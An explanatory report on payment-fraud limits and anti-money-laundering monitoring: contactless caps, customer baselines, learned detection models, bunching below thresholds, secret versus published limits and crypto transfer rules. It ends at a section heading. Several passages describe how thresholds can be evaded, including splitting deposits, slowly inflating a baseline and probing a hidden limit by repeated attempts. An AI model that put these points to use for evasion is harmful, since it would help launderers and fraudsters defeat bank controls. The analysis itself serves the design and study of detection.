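| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Limit on the total since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Alternative limit on the number of payments | Five | Five |
| Most that five payments can add up to | €250 | €150 |

The Commission set lower amounts for remote payments because it considered them slightly riskier when the payer is not physically present.

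The bank applies either the limit on the total or the limit on the number of payments. The EBA has confirmed that a bank that counts payments may let the total exceed €150, and that a bank that adds up amounts may allow more than five payments. A thief with a stolen card could therefore spend €250 if the bank counts payments, but only about €150, possibly over dozens of small purchases, if it adds up amounts. Either bank may ask for a PIN before the limit is reached if it suspects fraud.

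Even the €150 limit is not quite clear. *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* sets out the contactless rule, which applies the limit to the total of "previous" payments. Under a literal reading, a customer who has spent exactly €150 could make one more payment of €50. The EBA's answer refers to the sum of all the payments, which suggests that the new payment counts towards the limit too.

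Refused attempts do not count toward the contactless limit, because the EBA reads the rule as covering only payments the bank has executed. That makes sense for a limit on losses, since a refused payment costs the customer nothing, but a rule against card testing has to count refusals too.

### How a PIN resets the counter

The EU limits reset only when the owner authenticates, not after an hour or a day. A thief who doesn't know the PIN therefore can't spend more by waiting a day, as they could under a daily limit. The owner can spend any amount over a month by entering the PIN occasionally.

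For contactless payments, the customer can reset the counter by entering a PIN at a shop or a cash machine. Authenticating an online purchase does not reset it, according to the EBA. This is sensible because someone who approves an online purchase on a phone hasn't shown that they still have the plastic card.

The reset also affects the choice of identity key. Suppose a thief has spent €140 with a stolen card, and the owner, who hasn't noticed, pays with a phone linked to the same account and authenticates. If the bank kept one counter for the account, this payment would reset it, and the thief could spend another €150. With a separate counter for the card, the thief would have €10 left. Merging two keys can never lower a simple running total, but it can lower a counter that the customer can reset.

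An industry submission to the EBA made this argument for separate counters. It also said that no widely used system could add up payments across devices, online and offline terminals and different European currencies. The EBA agreed that a card and its digital version on a phone need separate counters, though it based its answer on the legal definition of a payment instrument. Someone who steals both may therefore get two allowances, unless the phone requires a fingerprint or passcode.

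### The end of the UK's fixed limits

The UK kept the structure of the EU rule after Brexit but raised the amounts. In *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale*, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, set limits of £100 per payment and either £300 in total or five payments.

On March 19, 2026, the FCA removed all of these limits. Its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) replaced the exemption for "low-value" contactless payments with one for "low-risk" contactless payments. Banks with strong fraud controls can now choose their own limits. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* also encourages banks to let customers set a limit or turn contactless payments off, as many already do.

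The change has had little immediate effect. The FCA expected most banks to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, and Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that banks were holding off on changes. Guidance from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, said that card users still faced a £100 limit per payment and had to enter a PIN by the time they had spent £300.

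Payment Expert (2025) explained that under the FCA's proposal, a bank's fraud models and its rules for requesting a PIN would become the main control, though it could also keep fixed limits. A bank can now allow a £140 supermarket payment that looks normal and ask for a PIN on a £20 payment that doesn't. Banks must generally refund customers for unauthorized payments, so they have a financial reason not to raise their limits carelessly.

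### Limits that customers set themselves

The EU is also revising its payment law, but the new rules are not yet in force. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to vote. The reform would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so probably not before late 2028.

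The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the EBA to draft new exemptions from authentication within a year of the law's entry into force. The text sets no new amounts itself. The EBA may base the exemptions on the risk of fraud, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The €50 and €150 limits could therefore change or disappear.

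The text would also give customers a right to set spending limits, per payment or over a period they choose, with different limits for different means of payment. The bank could not change a limit on its own. It would have to refuse any payment over the limit, give the reason and explain how to change the limit.

A customer who raised a limit remotely would have to authenticate and then wait four hours for the increase to take effect. The bank would notify the customer of the request immediately. Without a delay, a thief who had taken over the account could raise the limit and empty it within minutes. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change would take effect only after any existing delay had passed.

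These limits would cover all transfers, including instant payments in euros, which reach the recipient within ten seconds. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to let customers set a maximum for instant payments, per payment or per day. Such a limit is especially useful here because the recipient can move the money on before the payer notices anything wrong. But it does not protect a victim if a fraudster persuades them to raise the limit and then wait four hours.

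Banks would also have to monitor every transfer for fraud before executing it. A bank that failed to do so would be liable if the payer lost money. This gives banks a reason to check payments carefully, but it may also lead them to refuse too many, much as fines for missed reports can lead to defensive filing.

### Fraud rates and wrongly refused payments

Contactless fraud in the UK was low under the old limits. UK Finance estimated that it cost about 1.3p for every £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorized fraud, according to the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025). Contactless fraud totaled £41.5 million in 2023, up 19 percent from 2022, although the FCA noted that contactless spending had grown faster.

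Thieves were subject to the limits too, so these figures do not show that the limits were unnecessary. IBS Intelligence reported an FCA estimate that removing the £100 cap could raise fraud losses by 131 percent. If that refers to contactless fraud and spending stayed the same, losses would rise to about 3p per £100 spent, still half the rate for all unauthorized fraud. Most banks have kept their limits, so the estimate is still untested.

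Fraud figures also leave out the honest payments that a bank refuses. These can easily outnumber the frauds it stops, because fraud is rare. If fraudulent payments are of average size, fraud of 1.3p per £100 means 130 fraudulent payments in every million. A rule that stopped half of those, and only one in a thousand honest payments, would stop 65 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones.

Those 1,000 mistakes matter much less if the bank asks for a PIN instead of refusing the payment, because an honest customer can enter it and complete the purchase, while a thief usually can't. This is the main advantage of a limit that authentication can reset. But it depends on the customer knowing that a PIN would help, which the bank with the uninformative decline message didn't explain.

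### Velocity counts in learned fraud models

A fixed limit treats five payments in an hour the same whether they are bus fares or jewelry. A learned model can combine that count with other facts about the payment. It trains on past payments that investigators have marked as legitimate or fraudulent, then estimates how likely a new one is to be fraudulent.

*Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) uses velocity counts to train a model instead of comparing each count with a limit. For each payment, it calculates the number of payments and the total spent in 24 hours, using the cardholder and the terminal as separate identity keys. The model then learns which combinations tend to indicate fraud. A high count at a terminal may be normal in a busy supermarket but suspicious in a shop where several cardholders have suddenly started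 spending more than usual.

The counts also update faster than the model. The researchers left a seven-day gap between the training payments and the test payments, because human investigators need about a week to confirm which alerts are fraud. The training data therefore contains no examples of a fraud technique that appeared yesterday. But the model's counts can include a payment made seconds ago, so it may still detect that a card is unusually busy.

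EU rules already allow banks to combine a model with a fixed limit. A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment if real-time analysis shows a low risk, but only up to a maximum amount that depends on fraud rates. The maximum is useful because a model alone doesn't cap losses. If the model misclassifies a thief's payments as the cardholder's, the bank may approve one after another, and only a limit on the total will stop them.

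## Expected activity of each customer against one limit for all

Reporting thresholds and velocity limits usually apply the same figure to everyone, but $9,000 in cash may be a normal week's takings for a grocer and a very unusual deposit for a student. A bank can instead compare each customer's activity with a baseline, the activity it expects of that customer. US banks do both. They file a currency transaction report (CTR) on cash transactions above $10,000 for almost any customer, and they use baselines to help decide whether activity is unusual enough for a suspicious activity report (SAR).

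### How a bank decides what to expect

Since May 2018, the US customer due diligence rule has required banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and to have a "customer risk profile". According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the rule put existing practice into law. Supervisors expect banks to use the profile as a baseline for spotting suspicious transactions.

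The bank starts with what it learns when the customer opens the account. It may ask a riskier business about its total sales, its major customers and the transactions it expects to make. For a low-risk customer, it can infer the account's purpose from its type, so it may never ask a student about cash.

Later the bank can add the customer's own history, but FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* warns that history alone can mislead. A check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers. One that has deposited large sums of cash since it opened matches its own history but looks unusual for its trade.

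Banks therefore also compare customers with a peer group. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes grouping customers by characteristics such as occupation, type of business and transaction volume. Banks can then split each group by risk and set stricter thresholds for the riskiest customers. The review found that badly chosen groups produced more false alarms and could leave some serious risks unmonitored.

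An employee who can raise a customer's expected deposits can stop alerts on that customer. The FFIEC therefore tells banks to define who may change a profile and to restrict access to the monitoring system.

### A score for the grocer and the student

One simple way to measure how unusual a deposit is uses the standard deviation, which describes how much a customer's deposits normally vary. If x is this week's cash, μ the customer's weekly average and σ the standard deviation, the score is

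z = (x − μ) / σ.

In this invented example, the bank investigates any score above 3.

| | Grocer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly cash (μ) | $8,400 | $150 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | $800 | $120 |
| Cash this week (x) | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Score (z) | 0.75 | 73.75 |
| Weekly cash at which the score reaches 3 | $10,800 | $510 |

Neither deposit triggers a CTR, but the student's score is very high. That gives the bank a reason to investigate, though the student may have sold a car. The last row shows two problems with using the score alone. A student who deposits $600 of birthday money would trigger an alert, so the bank also needs a minimum amount. The grocer could add $2,400 of a drug dealer's cash to an average week's deposits without exceeding the limit, or about $125,000 over a year.

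Banks also set thresholds by percentile, according to the HKMA. This works better for irregular deposits, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of a group flags about 5 percent of that group even if all its members are honest.

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much the customer's profile adds, using synthetic data on 195,789 bank customers, of whom the bank had rated 2.8 percent high risk. One method counted how many of eight warning signs each customer showed. The other gave those signs, the customer's occupation and age, and a summary of their transactions to a language model that estimates the probability of a "yes" answer. Analysts reviewing the top 5 percent of each ranking would find an estimated 49 percent of the high-risk customers with the language model and 38 percent with the count.

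Two customers in the data each had one warning sign, international wire transfers. One was a teacher who had received a small wire. The other was unemployed and had sent out five times as much money as came in. The count of warning signs was the same for both, but the model gave the second customer a much higher score. However, the test measures agreement with a bank's risk ratings, not with proven laundering, so a model could score well by copying the bank's prejudices.

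### Sampling on both sides of the line

Whichever score a bank uses, it has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. Banks test the threshold by investigating a sample of cases on each side of it. If almost none of the alerts just above the threshold turn out to be suspicious, the bank can raise it. Banks also sample cases below the threshold to find suspicious ones they are missing, which is called below-the-line testing, according to Sardine, a company that sells fraud detection software.

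Suppose 4,000 customers scored between 2.5 and 3 last quarter, and analysts investigate 200 of them at random. If 10 look suspicious, the bank is probably missing about 200 cases in that range and should consider lowering the threshold. If none do, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of the 4,000, or 60 customers, are suspicious, but it can't rule out that there are some.

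Hong Kong banks generally review their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also after a surge in alerts or the launch of a new product. New York has written similar expectations into law. Its Part 504 took effect in January 2017, and institutions had to file the first annual certification of compliance by April 15, 2018, according to KPMG (2017). KPMG warned that the certification exposed the board or senior officer to significant risk if it relied on bad data or a faulty system.

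Part 504, as published by Justia, requires a bank to base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks and to test the system end to end before and after introducing it. The bank must document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analyzing whether they are still relevant. If it finds something that needs material improvement, it must record the problem and its plan to fix it. The rule does not prescribe specific thresholds, so an examiner can criticize a bank for having no good reason for its $10,800 threshold, even if that figure is sensible.

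### Enforcement when monitoring is weak

More alerts need more analysts, which tempts banks to set thresholds to fit the staff they have. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let available staff determine their test results. TD Bank's failure in the 2024 case was more basic, since its automated system did not monitor most of its transactions.

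FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would keep customer risk profiles but narrow the grounds for penalties. If a bank had designed its program properly, federal regulators could generally punish it for poor operation only after a "significant or systemic failure", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. FinCEN's examples include a monitoring system that fails to capture "material volumes or types of transactions", which seems to describe TD Bank's system. A few poorly chosen thresholds might not qualify as such a failure. The proposal does not bind state agencies, so New York could still enforce Part 504 in that case.

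### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts from even a good detector are false for the same reason as most high signals in Takáts's model of defensive filing: laundering is rare. Let π be the share of customers who launder money, r the share of launderers that the system flags and f the share of honest customers that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 80 percent of the launderers and 2 percent of everyone else. It produces 800 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so just under 4 percent are correct. Catching every launderer would raise this only to about 5 percent. To make half the alerts correct while still catching 80 percent of launderers, the bank would have to flag no more than about one honest customer in 1,250.

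Surveys suggest that real systems perform about this badly. *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a US bank trade group, found that the institutions it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Swift, the network that banks use to send payment messages, gives false-alarm rates of about 70 to 95 percent and says that 2 to 10 percent of alerts lead to a report. *AML Transaction Monitoring* (2018), a survey by the consultancy EY, found that staff closed 69 to 85 percent of alerts at the first check, depending on the line of business.

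These figures only approximate the rate of false alarms, because several alerts may lead to one SAR and a customer named in a SAR may be innocent. A bank that files defensively would also appear to have better alerts than one that files only on good evidence. The trade group and EY's clients had an interest in showing that the old systems were wasteful, but the arithmetic makes high false-alarm rates unsurprising.

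### A learned model at a Singapore bank

There is less evidence from working banks than from synthetic data. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses to find money mules. The system calculates 280 facts about each customer, including how the past 7 days compare with the past 180, and uses boosted decision trees to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule.

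Analysts confirmed 89 percent of the system's alerts in its first month of use, compared with 61 percent under the bank's fixed rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month. These figures imply that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alarms fell from about 82 to 33.

The bank can achieve an 89 percent success rate, even though the crimes are rare, because it selects so few cases for review. The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts review about 100. The model wrongly flags only about one in 2,000 of the cases it scores.

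But the model misses some mules. In tests on past cases, about 18 percent of known mules scored below the cutoff. The real share is probably higher, since the tests covered only cases that someone had reviewed. An earlier model at DNB, a Norwegian bank, involved a similar trade-off. It cut manual reviews by 51 percent but found only 80 percent of suspicious cases, according to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

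The OCBC result is still the strongest evidence here that a learned model can beat fixed rules, but it comes from one bank over a short period. The analysts who confirmed the alerts also read computer-written explanations of why each customer looked suspicious, which may have influenced them. It would have been fairer to show them alerts from both systems without revealing which system produced each one.

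Once most alerts are correct, reducing their number further can mean missing real cases. In a test on synthetic data in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), combining several models cut the alerts from 72 to 65, but the number of correct alerts also fell, from 64 to 59. The bank would have avoided seven investigations but missed five more real cases.

### New customers and slow growth

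A new customer has no history, so the bank has to rely on the peer group at first. After n weeks, it might give the customer's own average a weight of n / (n + 10) and the peer average the rest. A new shop that deposits $3,000 a week among grocers who average $8,400 would have expected weekly deposits of $7,500 after two weeks. This protects an honest shop from alerts while it grows, but it also gives a launderer who claims to run a grocery a large allowance from the first day.

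Comparing a customer with its own history has the opposite weakness, because a patient customer can change that history. Suppose the grocer's deposits rise by 1 percent a week, and the bank compares each week with the average of the previous 12. After two years the grocer deposits about $23,600 a week, nearly three times the original amount. But the 12-week average has risen to about $22,200, so the score is only 1.8, even if the bank keeps the standard deviation at $800. With a 26-week average, the score would pass 3 after about 85 weeks. A comparison with other grocers would probably flag the increase sooner, unless their deposits were growing too.

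FFIEC says banks need not update customer information on a fixed schedule, but should do so when monitoring reveals a material change. If a customer's baseline shifts along with their activity, the bank may never see the change that should prompt the update.

### Unequal treatment

Baselines treat customers differently by design, in some cases for reasons that have little to do with what they have done. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of international students, who often have new accounts, foreign status and transfers from abroad, all of which banks treat as signs of risk. The Treasury's 2026 idea of a higher cash threshold for long-standing customers would also leave newer customers with the lower one.

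Multerer and colleagues propose a test for whether a model treats customers differently because of their country. Country may also affect predictions indirectly, by influencing how customers use their accounts, so the test changes the country in the data while holding behavior constant. If the prediction changes, the model is responding to the country itself. On synthetic payments with countries added by the researchers, models that gained the most accuracy from the extra information tended to be the least fair. This does not show how unfair real banks' models are, but a bank could run the same test on its own models.

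At OCBC, the customer's age influenced the model more than any other input, and older customers received higher scores. The researchers suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. That may be a good reason to check on them, but a wrongly suspected pensioner still faces an investigation because of her age. If her account keeps triggering alerts, investigating it may cost the bank more than the account earns, which makes closing it cheaper than keeping it.

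### Scores that are hard to explain

An analyst can explain an alert from a fixed rule by pointing to the rule. OCBC's model combines hundreds of facts, so the bank calculates how much each contributed to a score and gives the ten most important to a language model, which writes a short explanation. Analysts said this helped them. But the best of three language models scored only 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and the models occasionally overstated a contribution tenfold.

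The contributions are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues report that low activity lowers a customer's score, but they conclude that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule, which is the opposite of what the lower score implies.

In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its guidance on managing the risks of models in 2026 and withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work (OCC, 2026). The OCC excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because it considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". A US bank with a system like OCBC's could therefore apply the guidance to the decision trees, but not to the language model that explains them.

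### The case for one limit

A uniform limit avoids many of these problems. The bank needs only the total of a customer's deposits, so it does not have to collect the customer's age or occupation, and a new customer is no harder to assess than a long-standing one. An examiner can add up the same deposits and get the same answer. Customers cannot raise the limit by depositing a little more each week or by claiming to run a grocery.

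A $10,000 limit for every customer affects grocers far more than students, even though the rule is formally the same for both. It would also miss a student's $9,000 transaction, which is much more unusual than a grocer going over the limit.

A bank can combine the two approaches. It might investigate any customer who deposits more than $3,000 in a week and scores above 3, and any shop that deposits more than $15,000, whatever its score. The first rule would catch the student's deposit but not the birthday money. The slowly growing grocer would reach $15,000 after about 59 weeks, and an employee would then have to check whether the shop was really selling that much more food.

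## Published and secret thresholds

A bank that used those two rules would not tell customers about the $3,000 and $15,000 figures, but anyone can look up the $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR). Card issuers also do not disclose many of the rules they use to refuse payments. Secrecy makes it harder for people to stay just below a threshold, but it also means that customers may lose an account without learning what they did wrong.

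### What publication gives

A customer who knows the CTR threshold can work out in advance whether a deposit will lead to a report. The threshold is the same for nearly everyone, so a teller can't apply a lower one to somebody she distrusts. Banks can also estimate how many CTRs they will file and what the work will cost.

Publishing the threshold also helps prosecutors, because structuring requires a purpose of evading the report, and people can't intend to evade a threshold they have never heard of. Waldemar Ratzlaf bought his $9,500 checks just after a casino and a bank told him about the reporting rule. If the threshold had been secret, he could have said that $9,500 was just the amount he chose.

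### Measuring who stays below the line

Economists call the crowding of people just below a threshold "bunching". *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* describes the usual way to measure it. Researchers sort the amounts into narrow bands, set aside the bands near the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gives an estimate of how many cases each band would contain if nobody reacted to the threshold. If nᵢ is the actual number in band i and n̂ᵢ is the number on the curve, then

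excess below = Σ (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ), over the bands just below the threshold, and

missing above = Σ (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ), over the bands just above it.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 deposits between $9,500 and $10,000 and 90 between $10,000 and $10,500, but a bank counts 160 and 50. That is 60 more than predicted below $10,000 and 40 fewer above it. The two differences don't have to match, because a customer can split one large deposit into two small ones.

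*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) applied this method to Spanish companies. A special unit of the tax agency, with more auditors per taxpayer, monitored firms that reported over €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates were the same above and below this threshold. Between 1995 and 2007, firms cut their reported revenue by an estimated €94,000 on average to avoid the unit. Those that moved below the threshold cut it by €276,000 to €520,000.

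Among firms reporting revenue just below €6 million, spending on materials was high relative to that revenue and wages were low. Hidden sales and wages paid off the books could produce that pattern. A drop in sales alone would not, though some of these firms might really have sold less.

Filers also bunch below thresholds that trigger only extra paperwork. Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, estimated that the average charity will report $750 to $1,000 less income to avoid more demanding reports to the US tax authority.

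Round numbers can produce a similar cluster, since people like to budget in them. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied Colombia, where public agencies may use a quicker procedure for purchases below a threshold. The threshold rises with the minimum wage every January, so they could separate its effect from that of round numbers. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold than the curve predicted. This excess made up 86 percent of all purchases in the last 5 percent below the threshold, and it disappeared when they repeated the calculation with the previous year's threshold.

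Colombia has a second, higher threshold, above which an agency must normally hold an open tender. Purchases that agencies had sized to fall below it attracted about 3.5 bidders, compared with 7 for those just above, and got smaller discounts. The law lets agencies enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and about 46 percent of these purchases ended up above the threshold that way, so a limit that applies only to the first estimate does not control the final total.

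The CTR threshold is much harder to study this way because it is a round number that has not changed since 1972. If the Treasury raises it, researchers could check whether the cluster of transactions just below it moves too.

### When to announce the patrols

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, modeled speeding drivers to examine when an authority should announce what it monitors. In a simple version of the model, police can patrol G miles of a Z-mile road. A driver gains V from speeding on one mile and pays a fine of K if police are patrolling that mile.

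If the police announce their positions, and the fine is larger than the gain from speeding, drivers slow down on the G patrolled miles and speed on the rest. If the police choose their positions at random and keep them secret, the expected fine on any mile is (G / Z) × K, so drivers speed everywhere if V is larger than this amount and nowhere if V is smaller.

The table uses invented figures of 100 miles of road, 10 patrols and a gain of $20 a mile.

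| Fine | Expected fine per mile if secret | Miles of speeding if secret | Miles of speeding if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | 100 | 90 |
| $300 | $30 | 0 | 90 |

With the low fine, secret patrols are too few to deter anyone, so it is better to announce their locations and deter speeding on ten miles. With the high fine, the same patrols deter speeding on the whole road, as long as their locations stay secret. Drivers may also gain different amounts from speeding. If half of them gained only $5 a mile, secret patrols with the low fine would deter that half on the whole road, which is better than ten safe miles. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests and concluded that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard.

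The model overstates the case for publishing thresholds in cash reporting. A driver who slows down for a patrol loses the benefit of speeding on that mile, but a launderer who avoids a large deposit can still bring in the same money in smaller ones. The model also measures only deterrence. In the first row, secret patrols deter nobody but do catch speeders, and banks monitor transactions in large part to catch launderers.

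Publication worked better in an Italian tax scheme. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) studies the scheme using more than 26 million files. The tax agency gave small firms software that calculated the revenue the agency expected each firm to declare. A firm that declared at least that much was exempt from one kind of audit, and many firms declared just enough to qualify. From 2011 the agency strengthened the exemption in one group of sectors after another and promised to examine firms below the threshold more closely. Firms that benefited from the exemption became relatively less honest, while firms below the threshold became relatively more honest. On balance, reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2 percent over six years.

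The researchers concluded from a model that the published rule did better than a secret one would have, but they did not observe a secret rule. Unlike the CTR threshold, the Italian rule also encourages behavior the agency wants. An Italian firm avoids scrutiny by declaring more income, whereas a depositor avoids a report by splitting cash.

### Random checks

Secret checks lose their advantage if they follow a fixed pattern, because people can learn it. A bank can avoid this by choosing its checks at random, which keeps them unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly how the system works.

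Random reviews also reverse the incentive to split. If a bank reviews a share q of all deposits at random, the chance that it reviews at least one of n deposits is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 2 percent share, someone who brings in $450,000 as 50 deposits has a 64 percent chance of a review. Splitting the same sum into 100 deposits raises the chance to 87 percent. Alternatively, the bank could make the chance proportional to the amount, at 1 percent for every $1,000. A deposit of $12,000 would then have a 12 percent chance of a review, and three deposits of $4,000 would have an 11.5 percent chance of at least one review, so splitting would make almost no difference.

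Random checks treat customers alike, but they are expensive. At the 2 percent rate, a bank with a million cash deposits a month would have to review 20,000 of them, nearly all from honest people. A review is also little use unless the analyst looks at the customer's other deposits, because a single deposit may look normal.

### Reports that customers may not know about

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Such a warning, known as tipping off, could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file, according to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC issued on September 2, 2026.

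The rule is hard on customers whose bank wrongly suspects them. Reason's *How To Recover From Debanking* describes how Bryan Delaney, a New York bar owner who made regular cash deposits, unexpectedly lost his bank accounts and credit cards in 2023. A bar owner could probably show the bank till records, but only if he knew which deposits had worried it.

In the three years before February 2025, 8,056 people complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a bank or payment firm had improperly closed their account, according to the Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025). Hundreds said they got no explanation, and some waited 30 to 60 days for their money. One customer's bank closed the account just after a $23,000 deposit, and the customer expected to lose their home before the check arrived. Another customer had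 deposited a company check and moved the money to a second bank. An employee said that this could trigger fraud detection and that there was no way to appeal.

These complaints don't show how many closures follow a SAR, since some involved overdrafts or hacked accounts. Fortune (2023) noted that no precise data existed on how often banks drop customers this way. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost accounts over a few months in 2026, which experts in the article blamed on immigration policy.

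Banks had asked regulators what they could safely say, and the September statement allows them to say a good deal. The law keeps confidential the SAR and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the facts behind it. A bank may therefore discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, ask where money came from, and warn a customer about money mule schemes. It may also tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. Banks may make these disclosures even if a sensible customer could guess from the facts that the bank has filed a SAR.

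The statement permits explanations but doesn't require them, so a bank can still refuse. *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory. A duty to name the transactions that caused concern would help customers like Delaney, and it need not reveal much about how the bank monitors accounts. A bank can ask about six cash deposits in May without revealing that its system raised an alert at $3,000. The duty would need an exception for cases in which the question itself could damage an investigation.

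### How long a secret lasts

A fixed blocking limit is hard to hide because the customer sees every refusal. If an issuer refuses single payments above some amount between zero and $10,000, each attempt can halve the range, and seven attempts can narrow it to less than $80. To make this harder, the issuer can count refusals, as firms do to detect card testing, or vary the limit. An alert threshold is harder to find because the customer sees nothing when an analyst opens a case. The ban on tipping off therefore helps to protect the bank's rules as well as its reports.

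Employees are a bigger risk, since they set the thresholds and review the alerts. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) cite several cases in which bank employees helped criminals launder money. The three also tested whether thresholds had leaked at Spar Nord, a Danish bank where one of the three worked. They looked for bunching, since if criminals knew an alert threshold, there should be too many transactions just below it and too few above.

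The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where it reliably detected splitting when criminals had split 0.5 percent of transactions. At 0.1 percent, it worked only on the larger of two datasets, and not in every version of the test. The researchers then examined about 300,000 real transactions from 2019, of two types with different thresholds, and found no sign that either threshold had leaked. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, and a year afterwards the pattern of amounts had not changed significantly.

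This is mildly reassuring, but the tests were weaker on real data than the simulations suggest. For the rarer type of transaction, one version gave −3.2 percent, although a good curve should give roughly zero when nobody splits. In the simulation, splitting 0.5 percent of transactions raised the result by only about 1.5 points, so an error of that size could easily hide the increase. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) warns that careful statistics cannot protect researchers who assume the wrong kind of curve. Comparing transactions from before and after the bank abolished the threshold requires no curve, but that test used roughly 4,000 transactions from each period and would probably miss a change that moved fewer than about 3 percent of them across the line.

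### A public limit with private checks inside it

Banks can combine published and secret thresholds. According to Jensen and colleagues, US banks generally set confidential alert thresholds below the public $10,000 threshold, so a customer who stays just under $10,000 falls in the range the bank watches most closely. Spar Nord also has other rules that can flag transactions below its thresholds, and extra conditions that keep it from flagging every transaction above them.

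The same design works for a blocking limit. A card issuer could publish a daily cap of $1,000 and ask for a PIN at a random point between $600 and $1,000, choosing a new point each day. A thief could not learn today's point from yesterday's attempts, and daily losses would stay within $1,000 even if an employee revealed how the system worked. The cardholder would know the most they could spend and could pass the check by entering the PIN.

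A bank can keep its inner checks secret from customers and still disclose them to supervisors. A New York examiner, for example, can ask why an alert starts at $3,000 and whom it affects. The grocer has no such right, and can plan for a CTR but not for a call from the bank about a $9,000 deposit.

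## Rules without a threshold: crypto transfers and border cash since 2019

People can stay below a threshold if the government publishes it, and a secret one may leak. Some regulators have therefore removed the threshold or lowered it so far that staying below it is hardly worth the trouble. Since December 2024, an EU crypto exchange that sends a customer's crypto to another exchange must include the names of the payer and the recipient, even if the transfer is worth a few cents. In 2025 the US Treasury ordered shops near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200.

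Suppose a rule requires data on every transfer of T or more, and someone wants to move a sum A without providing any. They need more than A / T transfers. For $6,000, that means three transfers if the threshold is $3,000 and 25 if it is $250. If each transfer costs $5, the fees rise from $15 to $125. With no threshold, every transfer requires data, so splitting the $6,000 into 25 parts doesn't avoid the rule and produces 25 records with the same name.

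Complete records make it possible to aggregate transfers later, but someone still has to add them up. If all 25 transfers go to one exchange, it can total them by the payer's name, but if they go to 25 exchanges, each sees only one.

### The travel rule

The travel rule requires firms to send, along with a transfer, information on the payer and payee to the next firm in the chain. Investigators can ask the firms for this information later, whereas a currency transaction report (CTR) goes to the government.

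The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, already had such a rule for bank transfers, Recommendation 16. It brought crypto firms under its standards in October 2018 and adopted detailed requirements for them, including the travel rule, in June 2019. Firms must obtain, keep and send the information "immediately and securely" (FATF, 2026).

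FATF lets countries set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros for crypto transfers. Below it, firms must still send the sender's and recipient's names and wallet addresses, which identify where the crypto is held, but they don't have to verify this information unless they suspect a crime. A customer in such a country who splits a payment into smaller transfers can therefore avoid the checks, but still has to give a name, which may be false.

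In June 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 16, mainly for ordinary payments. When one person sends another more than 1,000 dollars or euros across a border, the payer's name, address and date of birth should accompany the money. Banks should also guard against fraud and error, for example by checking whether the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. FATF thus kept a threshold for ordinary payments after the EU had dropped its threshold for crypto transfers.

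### A €40 transfer in the EU

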